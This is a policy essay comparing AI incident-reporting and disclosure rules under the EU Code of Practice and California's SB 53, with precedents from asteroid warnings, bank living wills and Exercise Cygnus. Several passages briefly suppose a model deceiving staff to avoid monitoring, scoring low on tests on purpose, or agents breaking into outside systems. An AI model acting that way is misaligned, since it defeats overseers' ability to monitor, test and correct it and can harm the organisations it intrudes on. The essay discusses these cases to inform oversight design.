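The EU's AI Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Article 55, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires developers of these models to assess and reduce the risks, secure the models, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

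The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing is voluntary, and a developer that doesn't sign can show compliance with the Act in other ways, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

A company that signs has to send the AI Office far more than California's Office of Emergency Services receives. It must send its whole safety framework, unredacted, within five business days of approving it. The framework must set measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and outline the safeguards for each. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached so far. If three companies expected to pass the same level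 in the same summer, the AI Office could prepare for it. If one of them got there a year early, officials could use its forecast to judge how unexpected that was.

By the time a model goes on sale, the AI Office should also have a full report on it. The company may redact this report only where national security law requires it. It can send a shorter interim version first and the rest within 15 more business days. The report includes all test results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. It also covers the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months and any discovery that changes the wider risk, such as a new way of improving capabilities. Anthropic redacted details of this kind from its August risk report, but under the Code officials receive them in confidence.

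The public gets much less, because companies publish only summaries of the framework and the model report, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. California requires a developer to describe and justify each redaction, but the Code's publication rule does not. European citizens who rely on the Code may therefore know less than Californians, even though European officials should know considerably more than Californian officials.

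The Code's deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm:

| Harm that the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

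A company must report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was involved. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, so companies have some room to decide that an event doesn't qualify.

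The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so in the Medicare case a five-day limit would have shortened only the delay between OpenAI discovering the access and notifying the Australian government. Even so, under the Code, OpenAI would have reported to the AI Office. Neither the Code's incident rules nor California's require a developer to warn the organisation its agents broke into, although data protection laws sometimes do.

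The Code limits how long companies can keep independent evaluators' findings secret. Companies must give these evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is no riskier than one already judged safe. A company normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days, though it can ask for longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk. This resembles coordinated vulnerability disclosure, with the deadline applied to findings about the model itself.

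### Who sees which part

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and adds another state government that receives incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 changes the division between public and confidential material more, because it requires independent audits from 2028. An auditor could read a document that the company considers too sensitive to publish, then tell the public whether the published version is accurate. SB 53 only requires a company to describe its approach to using outside assessors, so a company that uses very few could still comply.

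| Who sees it | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Framework, with redactions marked and explained; a report on each new model | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed for safety |
| Government | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Full framework, full model reports and incident reports; technical records on request |
| Auditors or evaluators | No audit required (Illinois will require one from 2028) | Access to models, including versions with few safeguards |
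| The company alone | Redacted passages, for five years; full risk assessments | Technical records that the AI Office has not asked for, for ten years |

### A jump inside one company

An invented example shows how these rules would apply to a sudden capability jump. On 1 March 2027, a large Californian developer tests a model that only its own researchers use. The model can do most of their work without help, which passes the highest threshold in the company's published framework about a year earlier than expected. Nobody has been hurt, the model has not deceived anyone, and the company may or may not release it. The company has signed the EU Code and sent its last summary of internal risks to California on 15 February.

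In California, the jump is not a critical safety incident, so the 15-day deadline doesn't apply. The company is not releasing the model, so it doesn't have to publish a report. Its next regular summary is due on 15 May, 75 days after the test. If the model's successors doubled in capability every month, they would be more than five times as capable by then. The law calls for written updates "as appropriate", and a careful company would send one immediately, but the law sets no deadline for them. The company might even conclude that automated research does not by itself create any of the three dangers in the law's definition, and leave it out of the summary.

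When the internal-use summary arrives, only a few officials may read it. SB 53 expressly allows the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general to forward incident reports to the governor, the Legislature and the federal government, but it doesn't mention forwarding these summaries. The yearly report doesn't have to cover them either. The law doesn't empower the office to make the company stop.

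The company itself may have to act, depending on what it has promised. If its framework calls for a pause at this threshold, continuing would violate the law, but the attorney general could act only if he found out. Employees who assess these risks could tell him, and the law protects them from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking it. But the company could also amend the framework on 5 March and wait until 4 April to publish the change, which might be the first public sign of the jump.

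In Europe, the AI Act may not apply to the model at all. The Act excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. If the company intends to sell the model in Europe, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the test for systemic risk, or of it becoming clear that the model will (Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024)). The company would probably have sent that notice months earlier, because of the amount of computing it used. The Commission also publishes a list of models with systemic risk, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. Neither the notice nor the list would show that the model had suddenly improved.

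The Code is more demanding. A signatory assesses risks throughout development, and it may continue developing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again. The jump would also make the company's framework out of date, because its forecast was wrong by a year. The company would have to review the framework and send the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. The review has no fixed deadline in such a case. If the review took until the end of March, the AI Office would learn of the jump by about 7 April, more than five weeks before California.

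The AI Office could then act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. But a recall does nothing if the model was never on sale, and if the company decided to keep it in-house permanently, the company could argue that the Act doesn't cover the model.

Small changes to the example produce quite different results:

| What happens | First report due in California | First report due under the EU Code |
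|---|---|---|
| The model passes the threshold and nothing goes wrong | With the next internal-use summary, normally within three months | With the updated framework, five business days after approval |
| The model deceives staff to avoid monitoring | 15 days, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No fixed deadline unless it leads to a listed harm |
| A thief copies the weights and nobody is hurt | No incident deadline | 5 days |
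| The model's agents permanently disable a power station | 15 days if it meets the definition of an incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 2 days |

The California Legislature wanted incident reports partly so that the state could respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". Its definition of an incident doesn't achieve this, because an incident must involve harm or deception. Legislators could fix this by adding a fifth kind of incident, in which a model passes the highest threshold in its developer's own framework, and giving the developer a few days to report it. The report could stay confidential at first, which would address the worry that announcing a jump makes rivals race harder.

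This would give companies a new incentive to set their highest threshold too high to be reached, since they could then avoid the duty. Outsiders would at least have a chance to notice, because the framework is public.

### Whether trade secrets can hide too much

Critics of these laws can reasonably object that "trade secret" covers almost anything a developer would like to hide. A trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. That could include a new model's training methods, how fast it is improving, and how well it does on an unpublished test. SB 53 allows a redaction only where it is "necessary" to protect the secret, but it doesn't require weighing the secret against the public's need to know, so a company may remove a fact that readers need to judge the danger if the fact is commercially valuable enough.

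The best available example comes from a risk report rather than a framework. Anthropic's policy is to disclose its redactions, much as SB 53 requires, but METR still found that the public version of the August report understated the company's acceleration. Readers could see that something was missing, but only a reviewer with the full text could tell them which way it would have changed the conclusion.

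SB 53 has no such reviewer. The company keeps the unredacted text, and the state doesn't check the redactions before publication. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a report whose redactions badly distorted its conclusions. But it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so the attorney general would find it hard to win such a case.

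Europe's arrangement handles this objection better because companies can't withhold anything from the AI Office as a trade secret, so officials can compare the full report with the public summary. But the Code doesn't require them to publish what they find, so a misleading summary could stay uncorrected. Illinois's audits could help if auditors had to state publicly whether each redaction was justified and whether it changed the overall impression the document gives.

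Vague wording may hide more than redaction does. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" defining its thresholds. A company could write that it considers a range of evidence about dangerous capabilities and never give a number, a test or a named decision-maker. It would then have no redactions to justify. A competitor that published a precise threshold with one figure blacked out would look more secretive, even though it told the public more. The Code requires measurable levels of risk, which gives officials specifics, but a company could still describe those levels vaguely in the summary it publishes. California could require measurable thresholds in the public framework as well. OpenAI's definition of Critical has faults, but it shows that a company can publish a definition specific enough to debate.

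### What happens after a report arrives

The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, lists California, New York and the EU as the three jurisdictions that require AI incident reports, but adds that "reporting is not response". It notes that no federal plan sets out what should happen when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Neither the June order nor the Key Practices would fill this gap in the invented example, because the developer has no release planned and its model has done nothing wrong.

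The same criticism applies to California's SB 53. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to receive reports, protect them, review those about incidents and count them once a year, but doesn't specify whom the office should call when a report is alarming. The law also allows the office to accept federal reporting rules in place of the state's if they are roughly as strict or stricter, even if the reports then go only to the federal government. California would then depend on a federal agency to pass on the warning.

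The EU has stronger powers but may not have enough people to use them. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the independent experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow frontier AI developments. Their statement, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, called for a foresight unit, 100 staff in the office's AI safety unit, and a way to update the Code immediately in rare emergencies. Without enough experts, a full and honest report of a sudden jump could wait weeks for someone who understood it.

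A response plan for these offices could be short. It might give an official two days to confirm the test result with the company, name the person who then briefs the governor or the Commission, and list the measures each can legally order. Writing the list would show California's legislators that the state can order almost no measures when a company uses a model only in-house. The plan would contain no trade secrets, because it would describe what the government does and not how the model works.

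## Precedents from asteroid warning, banking and pandemic planning

Long before AI developers, people in other fields had to decide how much of their emergency plans to publish. Astronomers have a public rule for announcing that an asteroid might hit the Earth, and they first used it for a real asteroid in January 2025. Large American banks write plans for their own collapse and publish only part of them. The British government ran a pandemic exercise in 2016 and kept the report secret until someone leaked it during the Covid-19 pandemic. None of these is a close match for a sudden capability jump, but each gives some evidence about the benefits and harms of secrecy.

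### The asteroid thresholds

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links the observatories and analysts that find and track asteroids. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together the space agencies that would plan a mission to deflect one. The United Nations backs both groups. They use three thresholds, which SMPAG accepted in February 2017. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* explains each one.

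| Response | Time until impact | Chance of impact | Size of object |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Any | Above 1% | Above 10 metres |
| Preparations begin on the ground | Within 20 years | Above 10% | Above 20 metres |
| SMPAG starts planning space missions | Within 50 years | Above 1% | Above 50 metres |

The 1 per cent figure is a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late to act. Preparations on the ground start only at 10 per cent because emergency planners need to know the risk corridor, the strip of the Earth's surface where the object might land. The 20-metre limit is low because an object only about 18 metres wide did a surprising amount of damage at Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013.

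The evidence is almost as open as the thresholds. Observatories send their measurements to a clearing house, the Minor Planet Center. Three groups, at NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and the Italian service NEODyS, then separately calculate the chance of an impact and post their results online.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The table follows 2024 YR4, the first asteroid to trigger a formal IAWN warning. Most of the details come from *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review NASA commissioned from a US Air Force colonel on assignment to its planetary defence office.

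| Date | Chance of impact in 2032 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% | A telescope in Chile finds the asteroid |
| 27 January 2025 | Just over 1% | The three groups agree that it has crossed the threshold |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN issues its warning, which the UN passes to member states the next day |
| 5 February | 1.6% | SMPAG decides that it is too early to recommend a mission |
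| 18 February | 3.1% | NASA's estimate peaks |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN gives the all-clear |

The estimate rose sixtyfold and then collapsed within a week because better measurements narrowed the range of positions the asteroid could be in. Suppose the first measurements leave a line of possible positions 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, with the Earth somewhere on it. The chance of a hit is then about 1 per cent. If better measurements shorten the line to 33 Earth-widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3 per cent. If the next measurements shorten the line again and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost nothing.

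In mid-January, a NASA analyst calculated a 70 per cent chance that the estimated chance of impact would pass the threshold. IAWN's public warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), said that the figure might climb to a few tens of per cent but would more probably fall back below 1 per cent. When the estimate doubled in February, anyone who had read the warning knew that the rise did not prove an impact was coming.

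IAWN's steering committee also decided in advance to notify governments again if the chance of impact rose above 10 per cent, fell below 1 per cent, or was still above 1 per cent when the asteroid faded from view around April, according to its published minutes, *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025). The second condition was met, and IAWN issued its *Final Notification* (2025) on 24 February. An AI developer could likewise promise to announce when further tests have ruled out a suspected jump, which would make it easier to raise the alarm early.

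SMPAG was more flexible about its own threshold. The chance of impact was high enough for mission planning, and the estimated size, 40 to 90 metres, probably was too. But the group decided to wait, because astronomers would learn much more by April and a short delay would do little harm. OpenAI used similar discretion in deciding when its Critical threshold applied. But SMPAG posted its decision and the odds on its website and said roughly when it would revisit the decision, so outsiders could see that the threshold had been met and that the group had chosen not to act yet.

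### Whether publicity did harm

Borzych interviewed 36 experts, went through about 900 emails and called the episode "generally a public relations success". Most press coverage was accurate. In the clearest error he describes, an amateur scientist posted a fairly accurate map of the risk corridor, a newspaper redrew it to cross several countries not on the original, and some smaller papers copied the mistake. The risk of such errors may be growing. Boslough (2026) warns in *Preventing and Correcting Spread of Misinformation About Near-Earth Objects* that asteroid threats attract the kind of coverage in which misinformation spreads easily.

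This is decent evidence that publicity did little harm, though NASA was reviewing its own work. Counting accurate articles doesn't show how people in Lagos or Mumbai, two cities in the corridor, felt about the news. Wier (2026) has planned a survey of how the public sees asteroid risk, which might provide better evidence.

The better-documented problem was that some people heard too late. Radar could have measured the asteroid's path very precisely, but the asteroid was within range of the only suitable working radar only until about 29 December, just as analysts were confirming that it deserved attention. A NASA infrared telescope in Hawaii could have observed it until 2 January, but nobody had told the astronomers there. The results were online the whole time, but specialists in asteroid composition don't routinely check those pages, and no system alerted them. Even when a plan is public,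 someone still needs to contact the people who can help.

Openness also brought in help that nobody had planned for. An amateur in Japan helped confirm the discovery within hours. A member of the B612 Foundation, a nonprofit, pointed the asteroid out to the astronomer Andy Rivkin, who later led the successful request for time on the James Webb Space Telescope. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) adds that public image archives matter because astronomers can search them for earlier, unnoticed pictures of an object.

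NASA did hold some things back. It decided not to publicise early work on how to stop the asteroid, and it told outside organisations that posting maps of the risk corridor was premature. IAWN's warning named the regions at risk, from the eastern Pacific to South Asia, but did not include a map. Leaving out the map was reasonable because it shows only where the asteroid would land if it hit, not the much larger region of space where it would miss.

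The silence about whether the asteroid could be stopped is harder to defend. Simulations suggest that if a single spacecraft rammed a 90-metre asteroid, it would take ten years to move clear of the Earth, and fewer than eight remained before the possible impact. Patrick Michel, a member of IAWN's steering committee, said in Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses* that this was "something we didn't really say to the public", because the experts were fairly sure that the risk would go away. The risk did go away, so the silence did no harm. If the odds had still been 3 per cent in April, the governments of Nigeria and India would have had a strong interest in knowing how little time there was.

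NASA then published the weaknesses within months. Borzych reports that a scouting mission would have had to launch in December 2025 and that nobody could build one that fast. He also reports that officials in the new US administration did not know the notification rules, and that one analyst working from Idaho did much of NASA's orbit work after wildfires closed its California laboratory. An AI company might hesitate to admit that so much depended on one employee, because an attacker could target that person.

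The public rules also had a gap that anyone could see, because neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office has instructions to monitor lunar impacts. After astronomers had ruled out an impact with the Earth, the chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon rose to about 4 per cent. Debris from such an impact might have damaged satellites. A lunar impact remained possible until February 2026, when astronomers found the asteroid again with the Webb telescope. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) calculated that it will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre.

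The comparison with AI fails mainly because an asteroid doesn't react to plans. A company can postpone a test to avoid triggering a warning, and a model might deliberately score low. Rival companies could also speed up their own work if they heard about a capability jump. Astronomers can check one another's findings because they can all see the same sky, but the first evidence of a sudden jump would probably sit on one company's computers. The asteroid case is therefore a good argument for publishing triggers and notification rules in advance, but it is much less useful for judging whether a company can safely publish its test results.

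### Living wills for banks

Bank customers do react to plans. Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, requires large banks to submit "resolution plans", or living wills, explaining how they could be wound up quickly and in an orderly way if they failed. Banks submit them to the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The biggest and most complex banks file every other year, and every plan has a public and a confidential section, according to the Federal Reserve's *Resolution Plans*.

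The public section names the bank's main subsidiaries and lines of business, gives some financial figures and outlines the strategy for winding the bank up. The confidential section contains the working plan, including how much cash and capital each subsidiary would need, which services have to keep running, and what might go wrong.

Publishing the confidential section could bring about the failure it plans for. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can't repay all its customers at once. Suppose a bank has $80 billion in cash and its plan requires it to file for bankruptcy before cash falls below $60 billion, because an orderly closure would use up that much. Customers who know this figure also know that withdrawals of $20 billion will close the bank. Once some of them have taken out $10 billion, the rest have good reason to hurry. The plan might also reveal which subsidiaries the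 bank would rescue and which it would let go, and lenders to the second group would pull their money out first.

News of an emergency measure can have this effect. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a loss and a plan to raise new capital, and customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. They were reacting to what the announcement implied about the bank's condition, not to a published living will. Secrecy is also risky, because customers who know nothing may assume the worst. The public summary gives them some information without revealing when to withdraw their money.

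The regulators publish the summaries quickly. The eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones had to file by 1 July 2025, and the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2025) released the public sections of their plans on 5 August. The agencies released fifteen more in October, about three weeks after those plans were due.

The regulators also publish the standard that the plans must meet. In September 2023, the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Guidance for Resolution Plan Submissions of Domestic Triennial Full Filers* (2023) set out in draft what the agencies expected from a group of large banks that file every three years. Bankers and their critics could therefore argue about the requirements without seeing any bank's confidential plan. By contrast, the US government has not published its AI threshold.

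Regulators also make some of their criticisms public. On 22 May 2026, almost eleven months after the July deadline, they published feedback letters on several of the plans (FDIC and Federal Reserve, *Agencies Publish Resolution Plan Feedback Letters*, 2026). In December 2016, they announced that Wells Fargo had not fixed faults in its plan for its own failure, and barred it from some kinds of expansion until it did. The bank survived the announcement, and its customers did not rush to withdraw their money. This is only mild evidence that public criticism is safe, because Wells Fargo was large and profitable and insurance covered many of its depositors.

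This arrangement depends on the regulators' legal powers. If both agencies find that a plan isn't credible, the bank has to correct it. If it doesn't, the agencies can demand more capital, restrict the bank's growth and eventually order it to sell businesses. The public can tolerate a confidential section because someone with these powers has read it. METR had no such powers when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. Among AI disclosure rules, the EU's come closest to this arrangement.

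The danger of a run is also smaller for an AI developer. If a company publishes the test result at which it would suspend a model, some customers may move to a competitor beforehand, but their leaving doesn't make the model more dangerous. Rivals that race harder after an announcement are a closer parallel to a bank run, but they need weeks or months to make a difference, while a bank can fail in two days.

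### Exercise Cygnus

Britain's government tested its plans for an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, held from 18 to 20 October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the health service, local authorities and several prisons, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* (2020). Ministers and officials held mock emergency meetings while a fictional news channel reported on the crisis.

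East Devon Watch's *What was Exercise Cygnus and what did it find?* (2020) quotes the finding that the country's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) described organisations that had planned separately and did not understand what would happen if half the population caught the disease. The national plan was spread over a 2011 strategy and at least eight other documents, and the report called for all the information to be kept in one place. It also found that local services would lack the capacity to meet demand.

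The government did not publish the report at first. Campaigners began asking for it under freedom of information law in April 2020, a month into the first COVID-19 lockdown. In early May, the *Guardian* published a leaked copy, which was 57 pages long, according to *UK was insufficiently prepared for pandemic, secret document reveals* (Peat, 2020). A week later, officials advising the health secretary wrote that the department had so far refused requests after "a balanced assessment of the public interest" (Department of Health and Social Care, *Future Handling of the Report into Exercise Cygnus*, 2020). By 2 October, the health secretary had told the prime minister that publication might now be in the public interest (Hancock, *Publishing the Report into Exercise Cygnus*, 2020). The report came out on 20 October, exactly four years after the exercise ended.

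In a parliamentary answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, ministers later gave two reasons for the delay. The government does not routinely publish reports on exercises, and it worried that publication might damage the response to the pandemic then under way. The second reason has some weight, because people who lose confidence in the authorities may stop following their advice. But anyone could read the leaked report from May onwards, so the last five months of official secrecy protected very little. The second reason also doesn't apply to the three years before COVID-19, when there was no pandemic response to damage. The only reason left for those years is that the government doesn't routinely publish such reports.

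The Cygnus report also could not have helped an enemy, because a virus cannot use information about hospital staff shortages to time an outbreak. The case for publishing it is therefore clearer than for CISA's exercise with AI companies.

The effect of earlier publication is harder to judge. The government says it accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each. One result was a draft pandemic bill that officials later adapted into the Coronavirus Act 2020, according to the ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2020). So officials did use the findings in private. But in the same statement, the government concedes that Cygnus did not cover other kinds of pandemic, or how to stop a disease from spreading widely. Both mattered in 2020. If the report had been published in 2017, outside scientists could have asked who was working on these questions.

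The two campaigners who had pressed for release, a doctor and a journalist, also said that the published report was the same as the leaked one and did not contain the full findings (Leigh Day's *Response To Announcement Of Publication Of Cygnus Report* (2020)). They wanted to see work on "population triage", the rules for deciding whom to treat when hospitals can't treat everyone. The department told them it had no such report, and they dropped their court case. According to Cygnus Reports, the campaigners' website, the *Telegraph* published a document in December 2020 showing that the department had received such a report from the health service in 2017. A month later, a health minister maintained in an answer to Parliament that the published report was complete (Churchill's *Exercise Cygnus* (2021)).

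Both sides may be right if the triage work was a separate document. Triage is an ugly possibility that officials would rather discuss in private, and a first draft probably does benefit from privacy. But the finished rules would decide which patients doctors turned away, so the public has a good claim to debate them before a pandemic rather than discover them during one.

### The Covid-19 Inquiry and Exercise Pegasus

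The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public investigation led by a former judge, published its first report, on preparedness, in July 2024. It concluded that the country had been ill prepared and had planned for the wrong pandemic, because its strategy was built around influenza. It also found that governments had run exercises but had not acted on enough of what they learned.

The Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. It also recommended that governments publish a report on the findings of any civil emergency exercise within three months, and a plan for who will act on them and how within six months. Governments may withhold either document for reasons of national security. This reverses the practice behind Cygnus, since publication becomes the norm and officials have to justify an exception. The deadline for the plan is as useful as the one for the report, because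 a list of failures doesn't show whether anyone is fixing them.

Britain held its next national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025. The government had announced the exercise and its purpose that January, so people knew there would be findings to ask for. Under the Inquiry's timetable, a report was due in early 2026 and an action plan that spring. After Cygnus, journalists and members of Parliament had no such dates to hold the government to.

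Pandemic planners can estimate from past outbreaks how many people will fall ill, how many will need a hospital bed and how long a wave will last. AI planners have much less to go on, because nobody has lived through a takeoff and the two jumps in cyber capability in 2026 are a weak basis for estimating the effects of a much larger one. But the British planners also went wrong by relying on past pandemics, since they prepared for another influenza pandemic and got a coronavirus. An exercise on a sudden capability jump would have to rely even more on invented scenarios, and critics can only point out a missing scenario if they know which ones the planners used.

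## Which parts of a plan need confidentiality

In nearly every case so far, somebody withheld part of the plan. The table compares the cases by the five parts of a plan, with a dash where a case did not deal with that part.

| Case | Trigger | Evidence | Response | Authority | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Public | Public, with redactions | Public | Public | Partly public |
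| Mythos Preview | None named | Totals and some examples public | Public | Public | Secret until patched |
| OpenAI's framework and Astra | Public | Partly public | Public, but incomplete when needed | Public | Partly public |
| Federal review of new models | Secret | Classified | Partly public | Public | Secret |
| Federal incident protocol | Public | Most detail for victims | Public | No lead named for a national emergency | General advice only |
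| RAND's games | Public scenario | — | Public findings | Gaps made public | Public, without names |
| CISA's 2024 exercise | Public scenario | — | Public playbook | — | Secret |
| Companies' "day after" planning | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| US–China incident channel | Not announced | Private messages | Public in outline | Not announced | Not announced |
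| California's SB 53 | Public, possibly vague | Summaries public | Public | Public | Mostly confidential |
| EU Code of Practice | Summary public | Full version for the AI Office | Summary public | Public | For the AI Office |
| Asteroid warnings | Public | Public | Mostly public | Public | Public within months |
| Banks' living wills | Secret | Mostly secret | Public in outline | Public | Mostly secret |
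| Exercise Cygnus | — | — | — | — | Secret until a leak in 2020 |

Organisations are most willing to publish who is in charge and least willing to publish their weaknesses. Outsiders can't read the trigger in four of the cases: the federal review, the companies' private planning, the US–China channel and the living wills. Banks have the best reason to keep their triggers confidential, since publishing them could start a run. None of the published triggers has done any known harm, but this is limited evidence because most of the AI rules are only a few years old and it would be hard to detect that a rival had sped up after reading a trigger.

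### Reasons for withholding, and when they expire

The withheld material falls under seven reasons. None of them covers a whole plan.

| Reason | What it covers | When it expires | Who outside can inspect it meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched flaws | Specific weaknesses, and evidence that would reveal them | After users install a fix, or at a deadline | The software's maintainers |
| Hazardous biological or cyber detail | Part of the evidence | Cyber detail when defences improve; biological detail perhaps never | Specialist evaluators and cleared officials |
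| Test items | Questions and answers | When testers retire the test | Independent testers |
| Security arrangements | Some weaknesses, and working details of the response | When the organisation replaces them | Security auditors |
| Commercial secrets | The causes of progress | When rivals catch up | Regulators and evaluators with full access |
| Frank remarks | Who said what | Perhaps never for names; within months for findings | The organisers of the exercise |
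| Diplomatic messages | The messages themselves | Often after many years | Selected legislators, if the governments agree |

Biological detail may never be safe to release, so planners should apply an especially strict test before withholding anything for this reason. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for how developers report chemical and biological tests of their models, so that the public knows what each test covers, how the developer ran it and how the result affected the developer's decisions. A developer can report all this without publishing a dangerous method. Staff of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit whose work makes it especially alert to information hazards, helped write the standard.

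Commercial secrets are the hardest to limit because they can cover almost any fact about an unreleased model and have no clear end date. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share the main conclusions about risk from its autumn review, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

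Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more harmful, because an outside expert who read the evidence might have reached a different conclusion.

At least one redaction seems to have hidden more than the causes of Anthropic's progress. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under a twofold speedup. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall speedup above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. Competitors can't copy a company's uncertainty about an estimate, so protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to redact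 that uncertainty.

A developer could set an end date for each commercial secret when redacting it. Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a training method would probably lose most of its competitive value within a year. The developer could ask an outside reviewer for more time, but would have to give a reason. Anthropic already promises to try to explain each redaction briefly, so adding a date would take little extra work.

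### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have dealt with a similar problem. In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed the requirements for a good military cipher, one of which was that the system should not need to be secret. People now usually state his principle as the rule that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key.

Suppose an army has a thousand cipher machines and the enemy captures one. If the army relied on keeping the design secret, it has to replace all thousand, whereas if it relied on the key, a short secret that determines how the machine scrambles each message, it can issue a new one the same day. The design is also hard to keep secret because thousands of people may know it, and some of them will eventually talk, be captured or change sides.

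The parts of an emergency plan that need confidentiality include the passwords that authorise a shutdown, the duty officer's telephone number, the questions in a test and the location of decoys. These details are short, few people need them, and an organisation can replace them quickly after a leak. Many people have to know in advance what the trigger is, what the main steps of the response are and who the responsible official is, so a planner should assume that this information will become public, as the Cygnus report did.

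Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, applies similar reasoning to AI systems that nobody controls. He recommends relying on physical and mathematical limits that even a far more capable AI could not bypass, such as manually operated shutdown switches for energy infrastructure and hardware that requires autonomous systems to obtain cryptographic authorisation. A government could publish a plan built on such controls at much less risk than one that depends on secrecy.

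One limit of the comparison with ciphers is that Kerckhoffs's principle only requires designers to prepare for disclosure. An organisation could follow it and still keep its plan secret. The case for publication therefore has to rest on other benefits, such as criticism and accountability.

Fixing a weakness is also harder than replacing a key. OpenAI took six days to stop the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in. A company that is similarly slow might need months of engineering to become faster, and an attacker who knew about the delay could exploit it in the meantime. The company can reasonably keep such a weakness confidential while fixing it, but secrecy offers only temporary protection.

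Ciphers also get much better testing than plans do. Researchers can attack a published cipher for years before anyone relies on it, whereas a plan for a sudden capability jump may face only one real test. Publishing a plan therefore gives less assurance that it works than publishing a cipher does, although an unpublished plan has even fewer critics.

Unlike a good cipher, which stays secure when people know how it works, a plan can fail because people react to it. The clearest example is a bank's bankruptcy trigger, because creditors who know it may pull their money out early and cause the bankruptcy. Before publishing a trigger, a planner should ask whether readers could cause the emergency by acting on it. For most AI triggers they couldn't, because an outsider who knows which test result is the trigger can't make the model reach it.

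### Objections that remain

A published threshold alone gives rivals little help. They learn more from an announcement that a model has reached it, though none of the cases shows how much such news speeds up the race that Bostrom feared. The risk of helping rivals justifies a short delay before a company tells the public, especially if it tells a government immediately.

Hiding the threshold would also make it harder for companies to slow down together, because they can hardly stop at the same point without knowing each other's thresholds. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to set up a coordinated way of slowing risky capability jumps.

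Another objection to publishing thresholds is that developers may train or test their models to stay just below them. A company that writes its own threshold already knows it, so secrecy can prevent this only when somebody else sets the threshold, as with the federal review. Even then, hiding the test questions is usually enough.

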